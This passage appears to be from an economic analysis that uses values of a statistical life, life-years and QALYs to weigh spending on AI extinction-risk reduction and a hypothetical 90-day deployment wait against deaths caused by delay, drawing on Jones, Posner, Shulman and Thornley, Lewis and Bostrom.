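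share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years of spending × value of removing all of it < 1

The last term is in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the initial risk were 0.1%, or if a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, the product would fall below 1 and the best amount would be zero.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with these inputs. Eliminating all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 years. The policy therefore costs about four times what it is worth. Jones appears to have mismatched the units, counting the effect of ten years of spending but setting the value of life against a single year's consumption. In a discussion of tsunamis in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*,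 Posner (2006) says that analysts must match annual costs of protection with annual expected losses, not total losses.

If the cost runs for all ten years, the number of years drops out of Jones's rule. The baseline product is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. In dollars, giving up a whole year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers each person's risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at a VSL of $10 million. Higher risks or more effective research would still justify spending, and many of the random runs include one or the other. The simple formula still gives a positive amount, but for a ten-year programme it falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year.

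Jones still uses the larger numbers. Gilson (2026) reported in January that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The correction weakens the first claim much more than the second. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Even if that has grown a hundredfold, to $5 billion, it is less than a tenth of $56 billion.

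### How much risk a dollar removes

At a VSL of $14.1 million, cutting the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth $480 billion to Americans alive today. A $100 billion programme would be worth its cost if it cut the probability by about 0.002 percentage points. The case for such a programme depends almost entirely on whether it could achieve that reduction, and the first writers to put a dollar value on extinction wrote little about this.

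Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) covered asteroids, a physics accident, climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion: 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future people who would never live, at $50,000 each. The price per life was low because he cut the standard VSL of a few million dollars a hundredfold for probabilities of death below one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons for this persuasive. For more likely disasters, Posner used ordinary values. *Reason* reported, for example, that in a talk he priced an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering.

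Posner's main method was to divide what a government spends each year on a risk by the loss if the disaster happened, and to treat the result as the yearly probability implied by that spending. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. Dividing that by a loss of $600 trillion gives a probability of roughly 1 in 100 million, close to estimates for an asteroid large enough to end humanity. A smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people was far more likely, at about 1 in 250,000 a year, so Posner concluded that the government should spend more.

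The same calculation for AI would divide $50 million by $4.8 quadrillion and get about 1 in 100 million a year, far below any of the published estimates. Parson explains that this does not determine how much to spend, because Posner compared the total loss with total spending and ignored how the probability responds to more money. The right amount to spend on a risk is zero if nothing can reduce it, however bad the disaster would be, and may be far below the expected loss if a cheap measure removes the risk entirely.

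Posner's particle collider case is the closest to the 90-day rule, because the only obvious way to reduce the danger was to restrict the research. Physicists had considered a remote chance that a new collider in New York would create a form of matter that consumed the Earth. Posner estimated the collider's net benefit at $400 million before counting this danger. He put the probability at 1 in 10 million a year, which made the expected loss over ten years $500 million, or $100 million more than the benefit. Parson recalculated it with a European team's upper limit of 1 in 500 million. The expected loss fell to $10 million, leaving a net benefit of $390 million. An ordinary VSL would have made the loss 40 to 100 times larger and could have reversed the answer again. The VSL mattered here because the collider's benefits were in money. The 90-day rule has lives on both sides, so a disagreement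 about the VSL would not affect the answer, though the disagreement about probability would remain.

*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny 2007) assumes that a defence programme would halve the risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century. It also counts the value of all future human lives, so its results do not show what a standard benefit-cost test would support.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply that standard test to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States up to $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save at least 181,500 American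 lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley deliberately choose inputs that make the package look worse, including a VSL of $7 million and a 7% annual discount rate. Discounting over ten years reduces the benefit from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. With their best estimate of a 0.5-point cut in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

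The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the current evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. Biosecurity also accounts for about $300 billion of the package's $320 billion in itemised costs, and AI for up to $10 billion. They say the pandemic measures would be worth funding just to prevent outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19, which they expect about once a century. AI has no comparable record of past disasters. By this standard, though, spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile, before discounting, if it cut the probability of extinction by just 0.0002 percentage points, or about 1 in 480,000.

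In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, a serving Australian minister, gave a public lecture that appears on the Australian Treasury's site as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He explained the VSL and used Jones's results to argue that extinction risk deserves large investments even if future generations count for nothing. Leigh described "above 8 per cent" of GDP as Jones's baseline, though it is the average of the random runs. He added his own explanation of why governments spend so little: other countries share the benefits of safety, future people cannot vote, and politicians get little credit for disasters that never happen. He also said that measures to slow or scrutinise AI systems' work on their successors could have high value "even if they modestly delay capability gains". The 90-day rule is such a measure. Leigh did not estimate how many deaths a delay would cause, so his lecture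 gives a reason to consider the rule but does not show that it would pass a cost-benefit test.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

A common objection to all these estimates is that a programme can pass a cost-benefit test at $10 million per life and still be a poor way to save lives. Charities that distribute malaria nets save a life for roughly $3,000 to $7,000. At $5,000 per life, the $10 million American VSL would save 2,000 people.

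Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risk when only people already alive count. He assumed a 1% risk this century and a programme that costs $1 billion a year and lowers it to 0.99%. He found a cost of about $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. That is much worse than the best global health programmes, but better than what rich countries pay for extra health care. A commenter on the post described a view that was probably a little more optimistic than their own, on which AI has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within 50 years and $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk. Saving a life would then cost $125, far less than with malaria nets.

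Shulman and Thornley's package falls between these. It costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, but a catastrophe of that size would kill people everywhere. If we count all of them, the package saves at least 5 million lives at up to $80,000 each, or $16,000 with the 0.5-point cut, which is still more than malaria nets cost per life saved.

These estimates differ mainly in how much it costs to reduce the risk. The table converts each one to the cost of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points. At a VSL of $14.1 million, that reduction would be worth $4.8 trillion to Americans alive today.

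| Estimate | Cost of a 0.1-point cut |
|---|---|
| Jones, baseline case | About $10 trillion |
| Lewis | About $1 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious case | $400 billion |
| Optimistic comment on Lewis's post | $1 billion |

The highest cost estimate is 10,000 times the lowest. The estimates cover somewhat different dangers, and the Lewis figure is based on the assumption that a larger programme would work as well per dollar as a smaller one, but neither comes close to explaining the gap. By comparison, using a VSL of $21.5 million instead of $6.6 million raises the value of the reduction in risk only about threefold.

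The objection is correct that passing a benefit-cost test does not make a programme the best use of money. Shulman and Thornley claim only that their package saves American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules the government already has. An agency that rejected the package because malaria nets are cheaper would have to reject those rules too. Nets and similar programmes also could not absorb hundreds of billions of dollars a year at their current cost per life. Preventing all 2.5 million yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria at $5,000 each would cost only $12.5 billion, so a rich country could pay for that and for safety research as well.

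The price of a malaria net doesn't affect the lives-for-lives comparison for the 90-day rule. If an agency valued every life at $5,000, waiting would cost $380 million instead of $1.1 trillion, and extinction would cost $1.7 trillion instead of $4.8 quadrillion. The break-even cut in extinction risk would still be 0.022 percentage points.

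## Counting life-years and QALYs instead of lives

In the calculation so far, the death of a 90-year-old counts as much as the death of a newborn. This matters because the 90-day rule compares deaths from extinction with deaths from delay, which come at different ages. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson 2026) reports that of the 3.09 million Americans who died in 2025, 77% were 65 or older and 29% were at least 85. Extinction would kill people of every age, and only about 19% of Americans are 65 or older. If an analyst counts years of life instead of lives, the average death from extinction is a bigger loss than the average death from delay.

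Agencies may count lives or life-years. As the Congressional Research Service explains, Circular A-4 recommends that they consider reporting both but warns them not to assume that a rule is better because it saves more life-years.

### What a year of life is worth

HHS derives its value per life-year from a 40-year-old, because that is about the average age in the studies behind its VSL. It takes each future year, multiplies it by the chance that the person is still alive, shrinks it by the discount rate r, and adds up the results:

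Discounted life-years = sum over future years t of (chance of being alive in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

At 3% a year, the 40.7 years that a 40-year-old can expect shrink to 23.1. Dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives the $611,000 per life-year that HHS uses. For QALYs, HHS also multiplies each year by the average health score at that age. The total falls to 19.5, and the same $14.1 million comes to $726,000 per QALY. The table adds the 7% figures from Kearsley and, for comparison, the result of the same division without discounting. (HHS divides unrounded numbers, so its values differ slightly from what the rounded ones give.)

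| Discount rate | Life-years left at 40 | Value per life-year | QALYs left at 40 | Value per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | $346,000 | 33.6 | $420,000 |
| 3% | 23.1 | $611,000 | 19.5 | $726,000 |
| 7% | 13.7 | $1,030,000 | 11.7 | $1,205,000 |

A higher discount rate makes a year of life more valuable because the same $14.1 million VSL is divided among fewer discounted years. A year of life 30 years from now counts as 0.41 of a present year at 3%, but only 0.13 at 7%. The value of preventing the 40-year-old's death doesn't change, but the value of preventing an 80-year-old's death rises from about $3 million without discounting to about $5 million at 3%, because most of her remaining years are close to the present.

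HHS's method only divides up an existing VSL. Viscusi has now tried to measure the value of a life-year directly from wages and workers' risks of death, using death rates by industry and occupation. According to the abstract of his new paper, which appears in Solum (2026), *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, he finds $600,000 to $800,000 per life-year at a 3% discount rate, more than he gets by dividing a VSL. His estimates are somewhat lower when he adjusts the death rates for age, and more than double at a 10% discount rate. A survey by Hammitt and Tuncel (2023), in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, suggests about $500,000. HHS's central value lies between the survey's figure and Viscusi's estimates at 3%, and its range at that rate, $285,000 to $930,000, includes both.

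### The 90-day wait in life-years

A life table gives the average number of years left at each age. In *United States Life Tables, 2024*, by Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), a newborn has 79.0 years left, a 40-year-old 41.0, a 70-year-old 16.0 and an 85-year-old 6.7. Combining these figures with the ages at which Americans died in 2025 gives an average loss of about 15 years per death. The average American alive today has a little over 40 years left.

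Let Y₁ be the average number of years lost in an ordinary death and Y₂ the average lost per person in an extinction. The break-even formula becomes:

Break-even Δp = (k × f × D × d × Y₁) ÷ (N × Y₂)

If the system would prevent 10% of deaths, the 76,000 lives lost by waiting amount to 1.1 million life-years, and the 342 million lost in an extinction amount to 13.7 billion. The value of a life-year cancels out, as the VSL did before. The break-even cut in extinction risk falls from 0.022 to 0.008 percentage points, or from 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 12,000. A wait that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.99% is therefore worthwhile when the analyst counts life-years, although it was not when the analyst counted lives.

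Discounting reverses part of this change. At 3%, the average person loses about 10.5 discounted years in an ordinary death and about 21.5 in extinction, so the break-even cut is 0.011 points and the same wait narrowly fails again. At 7%, the break-even cut is 0.014 points. Discounting slightly reduces the years counted for people with little time left and greatly reduces those counted for children, so a high rate brings the answer closer to a simple count of deaths.

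The 15-year average also depends on whom the system would save. Life tables describe the average person of a given age, but someone about to die of heart failure at 70 would probably not have lived another 16 years with a better drug. If patients gained 10 years on average, the break-even cut without discounting would be about 0.006 points. A system that mainly prevented car crashes would raise the average, because crash victims are younger. Counting deaths worldwide would also raise it, since malaria mostly kills small children. All these figures assume today's life expectancies, which AI might greatly increase.

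Switching from life-years to QALYs makes little further difference if the analyst uses average health scores for each age. The figures for American women in Hammitt (2023), *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life*, imply that the average score over the rest of life is 0.75 for a 40-year-old and 0.70 for an 80-year-old, so the break-even cut would fall by about 5%.

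### Does the VSL change with age?

An agency that uses one VSL for everyone assumes that a life is worth the same at every age. An agency that uses one value per life-year assumes this of a year. Hammitt shows that both can't be true, because the two values are linked at every age:

VSLY(age) = VSL(age) ÷ years left(age)

Remaining life expectancy falls with age, so the VSL and the value per life-year can't both be the same at every age. Hammitt uses a VSL of $10 million and considers a safety measure that cuts the risk of death this year by 5 in 100,000. If the VSL is constant, the measure is worth $500 to anyone, and a year of life is worth $123,000 at birth and more than $1 million at age 80. If instead the value per life-year is constant and future years are not discounted, the measure is worth about $955 for a newborn, $500 at age 40 and $115 at age 80.

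Wage data fit neither assumption. *Labor Market Estimates of the Senior Discount* (Viscusi and Aldy 2007) found that the VSL rises and then falls with age. Kniesner and Viscusi's updated estimates in *A Tale of the Tails* put it at $6.1 million at age 18, $14.3 million at its peak at 46, and $9.4 million at 62. The value of a life-year peaks later, at 54, and is higher at 62 than at 39. This partly supports Circular A-4's advice to use a larger value per life-year for older people, though OMB did not say how much larger. Doubling the value per life-year for Americans over 65 would raise the undiscounted break-even cut from 0.008 to 0.011 points.

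The wage estimates stop at age 62, and the evidence is much weaker for older people, who account for about four-fifths of American deaths. *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age* (Krupnick 2007) reviewed 36 survey studies and found mixed results on whether older people would pay less for safety. Among the studies that found a decline, its size varied. One survey that Kniesner and Viscusi describe puts the VSL at $9.4 million at age 66 and $4.9 million at 85. *The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha) instead used older Americans' spending on medical care that lowers their risk of death, and estimated a VSL of only about $1 million at age 67. Choices about treatment may differ from choices about dangerous jobs, but a gap this large leaves the value of preventing most ordinary deaths very uncertain.

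Agencies have still tried to adjust for age. In its 2003 Clear Skies analysis, the EPA valued older people's lives 37% less, a discount it took from a British survey that Kniesner and Viscusi consider a poor guide to American preferences. People over 65 accounted for 76% of the deaths the plan would prevent, and the discount cut the value of saving them from $36.6 billion to $23.1 billion. OMB officials replied that another part of the analysis had given older people's remaining years a higher value, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. The EPA abandoned the discount, but its 2023 estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases also put a lower value on older people's lives. The agency valued each death by the years of life lost, without discounting future years, which made a death worth $24.8 million at birth and $2.8 million at 80. Kniesner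 and Viscusi object that this is three times what the wage evidence supports at age 20 and about a third too low at 60.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, went in the other direction. In 2024 it told its analysts to test their results with a VSL for people under 18 of twice the adult value, or about $26 million. It had already tried a doubled value on a rule about window-blind cords, which can strangle small children, and the rule still failed the benefit-cost test. The agency withdrew the guidance in February 2026. It explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only four surveys of what parents would pay, half of them outside the United States, and that the value of a person's safety would have halved on their 18th birthday. It also warned that such a multiplier can look like a way of inflating benefits to justify a rule.

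Kniesner and Viscusi recommend using the average VSL for nearly everything, but a value per life-year suited to the age group when a policy extends life only briefly. The table shows how much the alternatives change the 90-day rule. For the wage estimates, it applies the value at 18 to everyone younger and the value at 62 to everyone older.

| Value of each death | Break-even cut (percentage points) |
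|---|---|
| Same VSL for everyone | 0.022 |
| Wage-based VSL for each age | 0.022 |
| Double VSL for people under 18 | 0.019 |
| 37% lower VSL for people over 65 | 0.017 |
| Same value per life-year, discounted at 7% | 0.014 |
| Same value per life-year, discounted at 3% | 0.011 |
| Same value per life-year, no discounting | 0.008 |
| $1 million for people over 65, $14.1 million for others | 0.008 |

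The wage estimates produce the same result as a single VSL because they put a low value on children as well as old people, and so average about $10 million per death for both extinction and ordinary mortality. Every other adjustment favours waiting, but the highest figure is less than three times the lowest. This range is small compared with the uncertainty about how many deaths the system would prevent.

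### Cost limits in health services

Health services use QALYs to decide which treatments to buy from a limited budget. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on new medicines. NICE now normally recommends a medicine if it costs no more than £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, and NICE had not formally raised it since its creation in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE expects the change to add three to five approvals a year to the roughly 70 it already makes. For very rare diseases, NICE says it can go as high as £300,000 per QALY.

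HHS's $726,000 per QALY is about 15 times the top of the standard British range because the two figures measure different things, not because British people value their lives that much less than Americans do. HHS estimates how much of their own income people would give up to be safer. A health service with a fixed budget has to consider what other patients lose when it pays for a new drug. If the NHS can gain a QALY elsewhere for £30,000, spending £300,000 on one wastes money that could have gained ten. The British government uses separate official values for a life, a life-year and a QALY when it assesses policies outside the health service. Nielsen, Chilton and McDonald (2026) propose estimating all three from the same set of preferences, so that departments using different measures would still be consistent with each other.

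How much a government should spend on safety depends heavily on whether it uses HHS's value per QALY or NICE's limit. Cutting the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves an expected 34,200 Americans, or about 620,000 QALYs discounted at 3%. These QALYs are worth $450 billion at HHS's value but under $30 billion at NICE's limit of £35,000 each, so a $100 billion safety programme with this effect would easily be worth its cost by the American figure but not by the British one. The HHS value seems the better choice if the money would come from general taxation, but the NICE limit would be right if it came out of hospital budgets.

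### The disability objection

Suppose two people would each live another 20 years if doctors saved them, and one of them has a disability that gives her a health score of 0.7. Saving her produces 14 QALYs and saving the other person produces 20. Disability advocates, including the US National Council on Disability, object that this makes disabled people's lives count for less. Kniesner and Viscusi say that QALYs have fallen out of favour for this reason.

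One reply is to count life-years when a policy saves lives and QALYs only when it improves health. This is roughly what HHS does, and since its health scores are averages for each age, nobody's disability lowers the value of saving them. This approach runs into a problem when a treatment does both. Saving the disabled woman and curing her counts as 26 (20 life-years plus 6 QALYs for the improvement), while saving someone who was already healthy counts as 20. Defenders of QALYs can fairly say their method avoids this.

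Another reply is to keep QALYs but vary their value. Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2023), in *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, modelled how adults with different illnesses would value a lower risk of death, and found that sick adults would pay more than twice as much per QALY as healthy ones. If so, a single price per QALY undervalues the lives of people who are already ill. Kniesner and Viscusi also mention a newer method, generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness, that derives the value of health gains from a utility function instead of fixing one price.

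The objection applies to the 90-day rule because many of the people who would die during the wait are already ill or disabled. Suppose their average health score is 0.5 and the whole population's is 0.8. Using individual scores lowers the undiscounted break-even cut from 0.008 to about 0.005 points, so the rule becomes easier to justify only because the people it harms are in poor health. If their QALYs are worth twice as much, as Bauer and colleagues' results suggest, the break-even cut rises to about 0.010 points.

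## When AI would greatly lengthen lives

The calculations so far assume that people whose deaths AI prevents then live an ordinary number of years. A 70-year-old who survives a heart attack might gain 16 years. If AI led to treatments that reversed ageing, she might gain centuries, and anyone who died before the system arrived would miss out on them. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and Bostrom have each modelled a technology that could either greatly lengthen lives or kill everyone. Both find that longer lives could justify a very large risk of extinction, above 25% in Jones's main results and as high as 97% in Bostrom's.

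### Wealth and longer life in Jones's model

In his later work on safety spending, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI. In his 2023 paper, he asks whether to use it at all. A social planner chooses how many years to run an AI system. The planner is a single imagined decision-maker who adds up everyone's well-being. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration.

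To compare the two, the planner needs a value for a year of life. Jones divides a VSL of $10 million by 40 remaining years and gets $250,000, about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. (HHS's VSL, divided in the same way, and the newer consumption figure of $56,000 give nearly the same ratio.) Running the AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption. It also brings a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption, which is a loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so the planner continues. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and the planner should stop when:

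value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. If the yearly risk were 2%, it would be 5. The value of life is already above 5, so in that case the planner should never turn the system on.

How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of her next dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. With γ at 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ at 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, the total risk is 2%.

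The results differ so much because utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, Jones's assumptions give a yearly utility of:

u(c) = 7 − 1 ÷ c

A year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, so even infinite wealth would raise its value by only a sixth. If γ is 1 or below, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. He notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1.

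In the fuller version of the model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole extinction risk comes at that moment. Let m be yearly mortality, g the growth rate and r the discount rate after subtracting the birth rate. With γ at 2, adding up utility over all future years gives:

Welfare = 7 ÷ (r + m) − 1 ÷ (r + m + g)

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone were infinitely rich, and the second is what people lose because they aren't. Jones sets r and m at 1% each, so people live to 100 on average, and assumes 2% growth without AI. Welfare is then 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare rises to about 342. The planner should adopt AI only if 342 times the chance of surviving is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%.

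If AI also halves mortality to 0.5% a year, people live to 200 on average, welfare with AI rises to 458, and the cut-off rises to 29%. The table gives the highest acceptable extinction risk in each of Jones's cases. His first row uses 1.01 for γ because this version of the model requires a value above 1.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
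|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk. More consumption makes each year slightly better, up to a ceiling, but lower mortality gives people more years. In his model, the last extra year is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting. If AI halved mortality without affecting growth, the cut-off with γ at 2 would still be 26%.

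The value of a life-year therefore matters much less if AI also saves lives. HHS's figure of $611,000, which assumes a 3% discount rate, is about 11 times yearly consumption. Valuing a life-year at 11 times yearly consumption instead of 6 lowers the cut-off for growth alone from 4.9% to 2.8%, but lowers the cut-off for growth with halved mortality only from 29% to 27%. The discount rate, r, has a larger effect on the cut-off with halved mortality, which falls to 18% if r is 3% and to 12% if r is 7%.

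Lowering the discount rate has the opposite effect. Jones's planner counts people born later, who would also live longer, and birth rates stay the same. With r slightly below zero, γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the cut-off falls from 7% to 3% if AI leaves mortality unchanged, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cut-off rises from 30% to 91%. In Jones's simpler example, with a fixed number of births a year and no discounting, doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time, so the planner would accept a 50% risk of extinction. An agency could use that result only if it believed that a larger population is better in itself.

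Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's simple model by letting the planner make AI safer by waiting and by adding growth of 2% a year without AI. Suppose AI raises growth to 30% with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause for safety work lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause makes people worse off in most of the cases Houlden tries, because it delays the growth. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The gains reach 3.3% of the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4%. In August 2025 Houlden corrected a related table on the best length of pause, which had missed some cases for pausing. These results leave out deaths that AI could prevent, which are the main harm from the 90-day rule.

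### Bostrom's rule for launching now or never

Bostrom leaves out money and counts only years of life. He adopts a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway, and considers only people alive today. If a person's yearly chance of death stays at m for the rest of her life, she can expect 1 ÷ m more years. Mortality of 2.5% a year gives 40 years. Let m0 and m1 be mortality before and after a successful launch, q0 and q1 the quality of life before and after, and p the chance that the launch kills everyone. Each person's expected quality-adjusted years are then:

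Never launch: q0 ÷ m0

Launch now: (1 − p) × q1 ÷ m1

Launching gives people more quality-adjusted years if:

p < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

Bostrom assumes a life expectancy of 40 years before launch and 1,400 after it. If quality of life does not change, the fraction is 40 ÷ 1,400, which gives the 97% cut-off. He has since said that he chose 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. If life expectancy rises only from 40 to 60 years, the cut-off is 33%. If life after launch is also twice as good, the two cut-offs become 98.6% and 66.7%.

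If AI doesn't change quality of life, the highest acceptable extinction risk equals the share of mortality that AI removes. A system that lowered everyone's yearly risk of death by 10% would therefore justify a 10% chance of extinction, if the only alternative were never to launch it. This result depends heavily on the assumption that mortality is the same at every age. An adult's yearly chance of death actually doubles roughly every eight years. Reducing it by a tenth makes her about as safe as someone a little over a year younger, which adds a little over a year to her life. For the average American, who has just over 40 years left, that would justify an extinction risk of about 3%.

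### How long to wait

Bostrom's models of timing are closer to what a regulator has to decide. In the simplest one, safety work reduces the remaining risk by the same percentage every year, and the planner can launch at any time. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk at launch, but some people die before they can benefit. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + a)

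Here a is the rate of safety progress. When the risk falls by 10% a year, a is 0.105, and the planner should launch once the risk is down to 18.6%, however high it was at the start. If the risk halves every year, the planner should wait until it is down to 3.4%. Very slow progress favours launching early because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also favours it because a short wait is enough. The planner waits longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

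Bostrom then adds three complications. Discounting at 3% a year makes the distant years of a 1,400-year life count for very little, so there is less to lose by waiting. Better quality of life after launch means there is more to lose by waiting, because people want the improvement soon. The third complication is that extra years may mean less the longer a life already is, so that ten more years would matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom therefore values a life of x years at x to the power 0.74 (a curvature of 0.26), based on surveys about health and length of life in which the power ranges from 0.65 to 0.85.

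The table shows the best wait in some of his cases, adding one complication at a time.

| Starting risk, yearly progress | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good after launch | And curvature of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | None | 4.4 months |
| 20%, 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20%, 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
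| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

With a starting risk of 1%, launching at once is best in all four versions unless safety progress is extremely fast. Curvature makes a modest difference, partly because a value of 0.26 reflects only mild caution. A person with that curvature would accept up to a 40% chance of dying immediately in exchange for doubling her remaining life, a gamble many people would surely refuse.

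Bostrom's later models are the most relevant to the 90-day rule. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, because researchers can study the system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25% for the following year and more slowly after that. The best pause is then 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20%. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing briefly before wide use. The 90-day wait in the example also starts once the system exists, when training ends.

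He also lets researchers test the system during the pause. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test, and the planner launches early after a run of passes and waits longer after failures. Compared with the best fixed pause, this lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% in one scenario but lengthens the average wait. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. In both scenarios people do better on average than with a fixed pause, so a rule that let an agency shorten or extend the 90 days based on test results might be better than a fixed wait.

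### The 90-day wait with 1,400-year lives

All of these models overestimate the harm of a short delay. Bostrom chose a constant mortality of 2.5% a year because it gives the right average number of years of life remaining. But only about 0.9% of Americans die each year, since most people are decades away from high risk. His assumption makes the number of deaths during a 90-day wait almost three times too large.

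Suppose the system in the example would give every survivor a 1,400-year life and has a 1% chance of causing extinction. With Bostrom's annual mortality figure of 2.5% and no discounting, a 90-day wait has to lower that chance by 0.59 percentage points to break even. With the actual American death rate, it has to lower it by only 0.20 points. If safety work reduced the risk at Bostrom's rate of 70% a year, 90 days would cut it by about 0.26 points, which is enough to justify the wait at the American death rate but not at 2.5%.

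It would fail again if life after launch were twice as good and the analyst discounted at 3%, because the break-even cut would rise to 0.57 points. About three-fifths of the loss from the delay comes from everyone waiting three months for a better life, and the rest from deaths. An agency would need good evidence that everyday life would improve so much and so soon. The 70% rate of safety progress is also an assumption, not an estimate from data.

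Longer lives also change the effect of counting life-years instead of lives. If a system prevented every death but left people with ordinary lifespans, counting life-years would lower the break-even cut from 0.22 to about 0.08 points, because the people who die are mostly old. This reduction disappears if the system reverses ageing. An 85-year-old who survives until the launch then gains as many centuries as a newborn, so the average death during the wait takes away nearly as many years as the average death in an extinction.

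### Discounting a 1,400-year life

An agency that discounted future life-years would not arrive at anything like 97%. If mortality is constant, the chance of being alive after t years is e^(−mt), and the sum of discounted life-years simplifies to:

Discounted life-years = 1 ÷ (r + m)

Mortality and the discount rate have exactly the same effect in this formula, because a year counts for less whether the person may not live to see it or the analyst gives it less weight. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) traces the idea to a 1985 model by the economist Blanchard, called "perpetual youth", in which mortality alone is enough to make people discount the future at a steady rate. With unchanged quality of life, Bostrom's cut-off becomes:

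p < 1 − (r + m1) ÷ (r + m0)

At a 3% discount rate, 40 remaining years are worth 18.2 discounted years and 1,400 are worth 32.6, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 44%. This agrees with Bostrom's results at that rate, in which a planner who expects no safety progress launches at a risk of 20% but never at 50%. At a 7% discount rate, the limit is 26%. The table shows the highest acceptable risk for other lifespans.

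| Average years left after launch | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| 200 | 80% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 26% |
| Nobody ever dies | 100% | 45% | 26% |

Extending life beyond the first two centuries hardly changes the cut-off at either discount rate. Abolishing death would raise it only about one percentage point above the cut-off for 1,400-year lives at a 3% discount rate, and less at 7%.

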